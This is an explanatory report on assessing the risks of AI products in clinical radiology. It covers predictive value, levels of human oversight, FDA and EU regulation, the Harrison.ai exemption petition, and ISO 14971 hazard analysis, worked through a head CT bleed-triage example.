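# Risk assessment and human oversight of AI in clinical radiology

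## What radiology AI does and what human oversight means

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and mammograms. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, looks at each examination and signs a written report, which the doctor who requested the scan relies on to treat the patient. A radiology AI product is software that clinicians use in patient care to analyse medical images or draft reports on them. Some products only change the order in which radiologists read the day's examinations, while a few issue results for examinations that no radiologist looks at. A hospital department considering one has to work out what harm its errors could do and how closely a radiologist must supervise it.

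The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, keeps a public list of those that use AI. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230, about 76%, belong to radiology. That version of the list dates from 4 September and covers decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The count may miss some devices because the FDA finds them mainly by searching authorisation summaries for AI-related terms, and its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not comprehensive. The count may also overstate the number of products, because each entry is one authorisation and a product that its maker has upgraded and resubmitted can appear twice.

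### One head CT, from scanner to signed report

AI can be used at almost every step of an examination such as a head CT. For example, an emergency doctor might order one for a 70-year-old woman who has fallen at home, hit her head and become confused. The scan is mainly to look for an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), which can kill within hours. The scanner produces image slices and sends them to the hospital's image archive, and the examination joins a reading list with the evening's other scans. A radiologist then opens it, scrolls through the slices, compares them with any older scans, takes any necessary measurements, dictates a report and signs it.

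Triage software (CADt) analyzes a copy of the slices before anyone has looked at them. If it finds a possible bleed, it moves the examination up the reading list or alerts a clinician. In the United States, the FDA's classification limits the output of its image analysis to triage and notification, and the regulation, in FindLaw's copy, prohibits marking or highlighting a place on the image. The FDA (2020) cleared CuraRad-ICH, a head CT product of this type, in April 2020.

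AI triage saves time, though how much varies. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI reordering cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes. In a real deployment, for blood clots in the lungs, the average wait fell only from 60 to 48 minutes. The simulation also found that the longest waits could grow unless the department adds safeguards. Moving some scans up the queue delays others, including any that show a bleed the software missed.

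Detection software (CADe) marks a possible finding on the image, for example with a box around a bright patch that may be blood. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), gives mammograms and chest X-rays as common uses. Diagnosis software (CADx) rates how suspicious a finding is, or describes what kind of abnormality it might be. A head CT example in RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* is Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, which helps a physician assess and characterise abnormal brain tissue. Some products do both, and the FDA has a combined category for them (Federal Register notice, 2025).

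Measurement software quantifies what an image shows. For the woman with the head injury, it might measure the volume of the bleed or how far the swelling has pushed the middle of her brain to one side. To calculate a volume, the software first outlines the region, which is called segmentation. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, note that outlining by hand is slow and that doctors don't always agree on the result. A wrong volume is probably harder to notice than a box in the wrong place, because checking it properly means redrawing the outline.

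Report-drafting software writes text for the radiologist to correct and sign. For head CTs, this is still mostly research. Hartsock and colleagues explain that most of these models work on chest X-rays, because large collections of X-rays paired with their reports are available for training, and that there is much less work on CT and MRI. By Mesko's account, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the kind that composes text, as of September 2026. It had given a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary text on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status brings priority review but does not permit the device to be sold. The FDA was also still asking for comments, until 19 October 2026, on how it should assess generative devices.

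In autonomous reporting, the AI issues the result without a radiologist reading the examination. A department can limit this to rule-out, in which the AI declares some examinations normal and radiologists read the rest. For example, Vara gained European certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

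### What an alarm is worth

Manufacturers usually describe a product's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. To judge how likely a flagged patient is to have a bleed, a radiologist needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. The counterpart for unflagged examinations is the false omission rate, the share of them in which disease is present. The last two figures depend heavily on prevalence, the share of all examinations that show the disease.

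The table uses invented round numbers: 1,000 head CTs, and a triage product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| Scans without a bleed | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Correctly unflagged | 810 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 = 50% | 18 of 116 = 15.5% |
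| False omission rate | 10 of 820 = 1.2% | 2 of 884 = 0.2% |

A prevalence of 10% is realistic for some hospitals. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reported bleeds in 10.5% of 2,960 head CTs. The 2% might represent a clinic that mostly scans people with long-standing headaches.

At 10% prevalence, half the alarms are real, and a radiologist has good reason to drop other work for each one. At 2%, more than five alarms in six are false, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity are the same. Test sets with a high share of bleeds can make alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. If 52% of scans showed bleeds, the product in the table would have a positive predictive value of about 91%. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov,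 Kusk and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52% prevalence of bleeds in two earlier studies of RAPID ICH, a commercial bleed detector.

The false omission rate also depends on prevalence. At 2% prevalence, one in 442 unflagged scans contains a missed bleed, compared with one in 82 at the higher prevalence, mostly because there are fewer bleeds to miss. A program that never flagged a scan would have a false omission rate of only 2% in the low-prevalence clinic, even though it would miss every bleed. The rate therefore means little without the prevalence and the sensitivity.

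The arithmetic holds up fairly well in one study of real scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* covers 435 head CTs from a trauma emergency department. Sensitivity and specificity were at least 90%, and prevalence was about 12%. The positive predictive value was 56.7%, close to the 55% that the method behind the table gives.

Antulov and colleagues found worse performance when they tested RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive emergency head CTs from a Danish hospital in 2021, using two senior neuroradiologists' readings as the reference standard. The software flagged 55 of the 63 bleeds (sensitivity 87.3%) and raised 203 false alarms (specificity 74%), giving a positive predictive value of 21.3%. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans found 60 of the bleeds, with 72 false alarms.

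Antulov and colleagues attribute the 21% positive predictive value partly to low prevalence, which was 7.5%. But at that prevalence, the sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 94.3% listed in the FDA clearance for this version of the software would have given a positive predictive value of about 56%. Most of the shortfall came from lower specificity. The most common causes of false alarms were thickening of the membrane around the brain and harmless calcium deposits, which become more common with age; the median patient was 67. The maker has since released a version with better stated figures, so these results may not apply to the current product. They do show that specificity, which the table holds fixed, can differ between hospitals.

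### Who looks at the scan, and when

The harm from a missed bleed depends on who else sees the scan. If a radiologist reads every head CT, the ten patients whose bleeds the AI misses at 10% prevalence wait their usual turn for a reading. If unflagged scans are reported as normal without being read, nobody sees those ten bleeds.

The oversight level is how much a qualified person reviews the AI's output, and when. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) names five oversight models. Those that require less checking give the AI more autonomy and carry more risk. People use some of these names inconsistently, especially "over the loop", so this report uses the working definitions below, applied to a head CT.

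| Oversight level | Who sees the scan | When |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A radiologist sees every scan together with the AI's output | Before the output affects care |
| Human in a parallel loop | A radiologist reads every scan without the AI's output, and the AI analyses it separately | Before the result is final, with a further look if the two disagree |
| Human on the loop | The AI acts on each scan; radiologists see the scans it refers to them, and staff watch its overall performance | During operation, with the power to step in or switch it off |
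| Human over the loop | Nobody sees individual scans as a matter of routine; a responsible group sets the rules and audits samples | Before launch, then at intervals after results have gone out |
| Human out of the loop | Nobody | Only if a complaint or a later illness brings the scan back |

Radiologists who oversee AI may see its output at different points in reading a scan. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists first-reader, concurrent-reader, second-reader and triage modes. In second-reader mode, the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's marks. In concurrent-reader mode, the marks are on the screen from the start, which can make automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, more likely.

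*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a parallel loop used in breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If both decided not to recall the woman but the AI had flagged her examination, an arbitrator reviewed it. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. Software for head CT could similarly compare the radiologist's report with its own image analysis and raise an alert only when the two don't match.

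It makes more sense to ask about the oversight of a task than of a product, because one product can involve two levels of oversight at once. When triage software moves the confused woman's scan to the top of the list, no one approves the move. If someone monitors how often the software does this and how often it is wrong, the reordering has a human on the loop. Her diagnosis still has a human in the loop, because a radiologist reads the scan and signs the report.

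The term "autonomous" doesn't specify the level of oversight either. It rules out a reading by a radiologist, and therefore the in-the-loop and parallel arrangements, but a screening programme that lets software report normal mammograms could still check its totals every week, audit a sample once a year, or do nothing. Specialists disagree about how much oversight to require. Venugopal and colleagues propose human on the loop as the practical model for high-stakes imaging, while *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* treats final supervision by a radiologist as indispensable.

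### Patient risk and provider risk

Patient risk combines the likelihood that using the product will harm a patient with the severity of that harm. Provider risk is the legal, professional and workload harm that clinicians and hospitals can face from using or ignoring the product. Brady and colleagues point out that clinicians have historically been held responsible for substandard care, but when AI plays a part, liability may extend to its developer and the hospital that installed it.

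Changes that protect patients do not always protect their doctors. Suppose a department runs the triage product from the table at 10% prevalence and, worried about the ten misses, lowers the score that triggers an alarm. Sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 74%. Per 1,000 scans, misses drop from 10 to 5, so five more people with a bleed reach a radiologist early. False alarms rise from 90 to 234. At three minutes each, the extra 144 take just over seven hours of radiologists' time to clear. If the department logs its alarms, it also has a record of each one a radiologist dismissed. If one of those patients turns out to have had a bleed, a lawyer can show that the radiologist overrode a warning.

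The risk to patients has gone down, but the risk to providers has gone up. Switching the product off would reverse this. There would be no interruptions and no record of overridden warnings, but every scan with a bleed would go back to the ordinary queue. The two risks can also increase each other. Antulov and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, and a tired radiologist may dismiss a real one. In that case, some of the five patients the lower cut-off was supposed to help would be no better off.

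## Establish what the product may legally be used for

Both kinds of risk tend to grow when a department uses a product for something its manufacturer never tested. Regulators authorise a product for an intended use, meaning a particular task, group of patients and type of user. A department should check the intended use before it looks at accuracy figures, since accuracy in one use is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

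In the United States, any product that analyses images to suggest a diagnosis should have FDA authorisation. Some medical software does not need FDA review because it only supports a clinician's decision, and a vendor might describe an imaging product that way. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, the FDA still oversees any function that analyses medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations under the revised guidance.

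### How to read an authorisation

For most US products, the place to start is the FDA's published clearance summary, which states the indications for use. The manufacturer's instructions add detail. From these documents, a department needs to establish what task the product may be used for, on which patients and by whom, and whether and when a clinician must review the output.

Two products for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, show how narrow a task can be. Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection circles suspected nodules on chest X-rays from Samsung's own machines but can't score their cancer risk. Its FDA summary gives an effective range of 10 to 30 mm. RevealAI-Lung scores the cancer risk of nodules on CT scans, but according to its FDA summary, the user must find each nodule first, so a nodule that the radiologist overlooks gets no score.

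The technology in a product doesn't determine what the product may legally be used for. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. The FDA cleared the product as detection software, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The underlying model may be capable of other tasks, but the clearance doesn't cover them.

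The department should check which ages, body parts and types of scan the product covers, and whether it is meant for patients with symptoms or for screening. An FDA order of June 2026 on one type of measurement software is a good checklist for other products too. According to PRIA's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026), the order requires the label to give the patient population, the intended user, the compatible hardware and the situations in which the software fails. If a label gives no age range, the department should ask the manufacturer how many children were in the test data.

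The intended user can be hard to identify. In a letter to the FDA, *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology complained that some intended-use statements fail to distinguish trained physicians from other staff who come across the output. It linked some of this vagueness to products that hospitals install across the organisation.

Samsung's nodule detector is authorised only as a second reader, for use after the radiologist's first reading. A department that shows the detector's circles from the start is using it outside its authorisation, even if the software, patients and radiologist are unchanged.

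The table compares an invented head CT triage product with an invented department's plans for it.

| | Authorised use | The department's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Alert a clinician to a possible bleed | The same, but night staff also treat "no alert" as a normal result |
| Patients | Adults | Everyone who has a head CT |
| User | Radiologists | Radiologists and emergency doctors |
| Review | A radiologist reads every scan as usual | A radiologist reads the night's scans next morning, after some patients have gone home |

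### What changes outside the intended use

Every row of that plan contains some off-label use, or use outside the authorisation. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device this way, because the FDA regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the states. Manufacturers have much less freedom. The FDA had cleared RadLogics' AlphaPoint for reviewing and analysing chest CT images, but not as the primary interpretation. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* reports that the agency objected to the company promoting AlphaPoint as detection software. Sales pages are therefore not a reliable source for what a product may legally be used for. A hospital that uses a product off-label may also have no evidence for that use, which could count against it in a malpractice claim.

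Using triage software for diagnosis changes the harm its errors can cause, even if its accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example (1,000 head CTs, 10% prevalence), the software misses ten patients with bleeds. In the authorised use, a radiologist still reads their scans. Under the hypothetical plan, an emergency doctor might send some of them home first. False alarms can also cause harm if staff treat them as diagnoses. Half of the flagged patients in that example have no bleed, and a doctor who believes the alarm might stop a blood thinner that one of them needs to prevent a stroke.

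Accuracy may differ in children. Software trained mostly on adults may mistake the seams between a baby's skull bones for fractures, or the thymus, a gland that is large in infants, for a mass on a chest X-ray. In an invented example, a department scans 500 children's heads and ten have bleeds. At the adult specificity of 90%, the software would raise 49 false alarms. If specificity in children were 70%, it would raise 147. Sensitivity might also fall, and the department could not tell from the adult figures by how much.

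### What a US clearance proves

US law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet general rules, class II devices must also meet "special controls" such as performance standards, and class III devices generally need full premarket approval. The detection, diagnosis and triage types described earlier are class II. Before selling one, the manufacturer normally submits a premarket notification, called a 510(k), and the FDA must find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (FDA notice, Federal Register, 2025). The new device needs the same intended use as the older one, and any technical differences must not make it less safe or effective or raise new kinds of safety question.

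Manufacturers of AI products support the comparison with tests. Some run the software alone on a set of images, and others run a reader study, in which several doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. These tests provide real evidence, but clearance doesn't require proof that patients live longer or recover better, and it doesn't show that the product is better than its competitors.

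It also does not show that the product will perform as well in a particular hospital. RAPID ICH, for example, fell well short of its stated specificity in the Danish hospital. The version in use may also differ from the one tested. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can release certain updates without a new submission because the FDA has agreed to them in advance. The department should check which version the published figures describe.

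### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells AI for chest X-rays and brain CTs, asked the FDA to drop the 510(k) requirement for many detection, diagnosis and triage products. The exemption would have applied only to manufacturers with an earlier clearance. For a triage product, that clearance had to be for triage. For a detection, diagnosis or combined product, it could be for any of those three types. A company with a cleared lung nodule detector could therefore have launched software that diagnoses breast lesions without an FDA review.

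The American College of Radiology's letter lists the new duties manufacturers would have accepted in exchange. Manufacturers would have had to monitor performance after launch, let hospitals export the AI's results, and put the instructions for use inside the software. They would also have had to sell only to sites with a training programme that identified which users were qualified to interpret images without the device.

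Harrison.ai argued that slow regulation also harms patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company puts the projected US shortage at up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It says software that checks for more than 100 findings at once could catch disease earlier, especially in rural areas, where an X-ray taken at night may go unread for a long time.

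Many of the ACR members who commented doubted that one clearance proves a company can build good software for other body parts or types of scan. They also feared that responsibility for assuring safety would shift to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. The college didn't oppose the petition outright, but it proposed conditions in case the FDA granted it, including public summaries of each product and compulsory participation in an independent performance registry.

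The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before its 180-day deadline to answer. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the agency had missed that deadline. The FDA argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, in the 16-page letter, the FDA did not accept that a company with one clearance had shown it could develop the next product properly. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared for one type of detection or diagnosis software, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorisation for similar software.

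Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same statistic, arguing that if even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The statistic alone isn't enough to decide between the two views, since the FDA puts many kinds of 510(k) submissions on hold to ask for more information. Deciding would require knowing at least how often it does so for other devices, and whether the extra testing uncovered products that performed badly.

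The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable. Testing whether software finds lesions is different from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion the user has already found. And the petition would have let each manufacturer assess its product's risk and decide what monitoring was proportionate, without giving the FDA a way to evaluate the plan.

When the FDA considers an exemption, one factor is whether users would readily detect a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. The petition claimed that licensed radiologists would do so by looking at the images, or that routine testing would reveal the change. In the part of the letter that matters most for human oversight, the FDA rejected this claim as too broad. Radiologists often don't know the true diagnosis when reading the images, and by the time they learn it, the device's output may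 already have contributed to a wrong diagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

A hypothetical example shows how a change in software performance could go unnoticed. A radiologist reads 50 screening mammograms a day with detection software, and an update lowers its specificity from 94% to 90%. False alarms rise from about three a day to about five, which the radiologist could easily mistake for a run of difficult cases. A loss of sensitivity is even harder to notice. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the software misses one extra cancer in every 2,000 examinations, or one every 40 working days. If the radiologist misses that cancer too, nothing on the screen shows the error.

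A radiologist might still be good at dismissing a box drawn around an obviously harmless shadow, but noticing that errors have become more common is a different skill, and probably requires someone to keep count. In its reply, Harrison.ai relies on clinicians to catch individual errors. It favours accepting tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, partly because "clinicians routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". The ACR suggests something similar, provided the users are qualified to interpret images on their own.

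The FDA pointed to change control plans as another way to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai answered that the main obstacle is the standard of evidence, which these plans do not change.

### Report-drafting software

In the United States, companies cannot sell software that drafts a report from an image until the FDA authorises it. Some radiology practices already use these tools before authorisation, in research studies that an ethics board has approved (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). A department that wants to try one should therefore expect to follow a study protocol with its own rules on consent and review. A tool that only tidies up a radiologist's dictation is different because it doesn't interpret the image.

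Several companies advertise a Breakthrough designation, which is easy to mistake for a clearance. Cognita received one for chest X-ray reports in March 2026, reportedly the first for a generative model in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc followed in June and Harrison.ai in November. The designation gives a company priority review, more regular contact with the FDA and, where appropriate, more flexible trial designs. The FDA doesn't usually explain why a device qualified.

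Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its drafting software as investigational and notes that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have gained marketing authorisation, though some of the others are presumably still in development. The company also reports that draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they included on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Neither figure measures how often a radiologist signs a draft that contains a mistake.

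These products are hard to authorise partly because they can produce so many outputs. A bleed detector has two possible outputs, which a manufacturer can check against a few hundred scans. A draft report might include any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and can still invent things.

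In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* acknowledges that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may no longer be practical (quoted in RAPS, 2026). The paper changes no rules, and the FDA stresses on its web page that it is not even draft guidance. It does propose that risk rises as the software pushes users more strongly towards an action or acts by itself, and as the consequences of a wrong output get worse (summarised by the law firm Covington, 2026).

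### International risk categories and European device classes

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a similar framework, which sorts medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output. Its categories run from I, with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, with the greatest. The brackets here show the class that European Union guidance matches to each combination under the Medical Device Regulation.

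| Patient's condition | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (class III) | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) |
| Serious | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |

A brain haemorrhage is critical because the patient may die without quick treatment. Triage software for bleeds drives the next step, so it falls into category III and class IIb. If a manufacturer wanted the same algorithm to issue final results on scans that no radiologist reads, its output would become the diagnosis, and it would fall into category IV and class III in the table, even if the code were unchanged.

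The regulation defines the classes by the harm a bad decision could do. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It becomes class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The classification depends heavily on how one reads "could", since almost any missed cancer might eventually kill. The guidance narrows the meaning according to how directly the output determines care.

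From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale. The notified body scrutinises the evidence more closely for higher classes. A hospital can't work out from the class how closely to supervise the product, so the department has to go back to the intended purpose and the instructions. European class IIb is unrelated to class II in the United States, despite the similar names.

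### Laws on human review

The EU's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this settled since EU lawmakers reached a deal in May 2026 on amending the Act.

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result, and stop the system. How much oversight the design must allow depends on the risk, the system's autonomy, and the setting. Article 26 requires a hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

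None of this requires a radiologist to read every examination. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally verify the match. The lawmakers wrote no similar rule for medical images. Article 14 therefore seems compatible with human on the loop, and it need not rule out a product such as Vara's, which reports normal mammograms by itself.

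Manufacturers and hospitals also have a year longer to prepare than the original Act gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, moves the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the law firm Cooley. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain Articles 14 and 26.

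In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the Medical Device Regulation, which would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where these duties no longer apply directly. A European department should check the proposal's status before planning around the 2028 date. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

In the United States, a product's FDA authorisation doesn't override state law. Texas has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 under Senate Bill 1188, provided that they act within their licence, review all records created with AI to the standards of the state medical board, and tell patients they are using AI. A report that software issues by itself looks like such a record, so a Texas hospital would probably need to have it reviewed. The law is less clear about whether reviewing the record means looking at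 the images again or only checking the text.

Federal rules on mammography are stricter. Every report must name the qualified physician who interpreted the mammogram, so the rules do not appear to allow a report made without a physician. Even if the FDA cleared software to rule out cancer on screening mammograms, these rules would probably have to change before US radiologists could stop reading those mammograms.

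## List and rate the ways a patient could be harmed

Once a department knows what it may use a product for, it can work out how that use might injure someone. The usual method comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It is written mainly for manufacturers, but van Vroonhoven (2022) notes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that other parties involved in a device's life can use it too, so a hospital can follow the same steps.

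### From hazard to harm

The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, and harm as the injury that may follow. For the woman who fell at home, the hazard is that the software misses a thin bleed at the edge of her brain and sends no alert. The hazardous situation is that her scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue on a busy evening, so she sits in a corridor for three hours with a growing bleed that nobody knows about. The harm would be brain damage or death.

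People often disagree about which link in such a chain is the hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a bug that makes software display the wrong medication. The bug, the display and the medication all fit the standard's definition of a hazard. It probably doesn't matter much which one a hospital picks, as long as the team writes down the whole chain, because the team could prevent the harm at any link.

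The team should write a chain for the authorised use and for every foreseeable misuse, including the earlier example of night staff who treat "no alert" as a normal result. Van Vroonhoven explains that rating only the worst outcome is also a mistake, because a milder injury may happen so much more often that it is the bigger risk.

The team then rates each chain for the severity of the harm and its probability. It can calculate the probability by multiplying P1, the chance that the hazardous situation arises, by P2, the chance that it then leads to harm. Separating the two is useful for AI because accuracy figures relate only to P1. They measure how often the software errs, but not how often an error reaches a patient and injures them.

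If a risk is above the limit that the department set in advance, the team has to reduce it. The standard ranks designing the hazard out as the best way to do this, followed by protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and then by warnings, instructions and training. A hospital can't redesign the software, but it can remove some hazards altogether, for example by switching the product off for children. The ranking also matters for human oversight. A reporting system that won't release a result until a radiologist has opened the images is a protective measure, and is probably more reliable than a line in the manual telling radiologists to check every result, which is only an instruction.

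After adding a control, the team estimates the remaining risk, which the standard calls residual risk, and checks that the control hasn't created a new risk. If it isn't practicable to reduce the residual risk further, the team weighs it against the benefit of using the product. Finally, the team considers all the residual risks together, since several small ones can add up to a large one.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning in June 2026. NSF, a certification body, praises the guidance for its 15-row table of hazards, which includes biased data and users' overtrust, but finds little in it on how to measure them (*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, 2026). The guidance does not cover large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026), so a department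 that wants to try report-drafting software has to draw up its own list of hazards.

### A year of head CTs

In an invented example, a hospital runs bleed-triage software on 2,000 head CTs a year, 10% of which show a bleed. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the software flags 180 of the 200 bleeds, misses 20, and raises 180 false alarms.

The 20 unflagged bleeds are 1% of all scans, so P1 is 1%. If delay matters in one in ten of these cases, perhaps because the bleed is growing quickly or the patient takes blood thinners, P2 is 10%. The probability of harm is P1 × P2, or 0.1% per scan, so two patients a year are at risk.

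The department now adds a rule that a radiologist must read every head CT within an hour, whether or not the software flags it. The software still leaves 20 bleeds unflagged, so P1 stays the same, but fewer patients should deteriorate in one hour than over a long evening. If delay now matters in only one case in 100, P2 falls to 1%, and the number of patients at risk falls from 2 a year to 0.2, or one every five years. Raising the software's sensitivity to 95% instead of adding the rule would only halve the risk, to one patient a year.

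The result depends on whether the department keeps to its rule. If one of the 20 scans still waits as long as before, that scan contributes 0.1 patients a year and the other 19 contribute 0.19. The total is 0.29, about a third of it from the late scan. The department therefore has to count its late readings, especially at night. It also has to check what else the rule delays, since a radiologist who drops other work to meet the deadline leaves another patient waiting.

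P2 is the least certain number in the calculation. A department can measure how many bleeds the software misses, and an error in that count may not change the answer much. At the 87.3% sensitivity that RAPID ICH achieved in the Danish hospital, the software would leave about 25 bleeds unflagged, and 2.5 patients a year would be at risk without the rule. With the original estimate of missed bleeds, the figure would be four if delay mattered in one case in five instead of one in ten. Neurosurgeons and old case records can help narrow the range for P2. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), which gives general guidance on the standard, also covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A cautious team would rate those by severity alone.

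### What can go wrong

**Missed findings.** Breast screening provides some of the best counts of AI errors. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening mammograms. Five of the studies tested Transpara, commercial software that scores how suspicious each examination is, up to 10. In the Norwegian study, with the cut-off at 9, Transpara missed 212 cancers in 122,969 examinations. Those misses were 22% of the 957 cancers, though only 0.17% of the examinations.

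Radiologists had found 99 of those 212 cancers at screening, so a human reading protected these women from harm caused by the software's error. The other 113 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one, so the radiologists hadn't detected them at screening either. Some may not have been visible at the time. Most of the 212 cancers were invasive, so the potential harm is severe.

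**False alarms.** In the same study, Transpara flagged 11,638 examinations of women without cancer, about 9.5% of the total. With the cut-off at 5, the review's combined estimate is nearly 47%. If a clinic acted on every alarm, these women would have more imaging, and some would have an unnecessary biopsy. The seven studies were retrospective and recorded errors, not injuries.

*Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (Gadepally, Gomella and colleagues, 2022) describes errors with odd causes. One experimental model mistook the tips of chest drains for collapsed lungs, the condition the drains treat. Another, built to find surgical needles left inside patients, flagged the edge of a blanket, the wires that hold a breastbone together, and the letter "L" that marks the patient's left side. A radiologist would dismiss the letter at once, but a surgeon who saw only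 the alert might order another scan or even reopen the wound.

**Urgent cases pushed down the list.** Moving some scans up the list delays other patients, and these delays may get worse as a department buys more products. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a scenario in which three AI tools process a single chest CT, each with its own definition of urgent. If several tools can send scans to the top of the list, a patient with an emergency that none of them is designed to detect, such as a torn aorta, may have to wait behind several false alarms.

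**Wrong patient or wrong image.** *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends automatic checks that each scan is of the right type and body part before the software analyses it. Those checks would not catch a head CT filed under another patient's name. If two patients' scans are swapped, one may be treated for a bleed they don't have while the other is sent home with an untreated bleed.

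It's hard to say how often these failures happen. Of the seven studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, only one reported whether the software had failed to process any images (it hadn't, in 114,421 examinations), and only one checked whether the software had put marks in the wrong place. Incident reports may fill some of the gap. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

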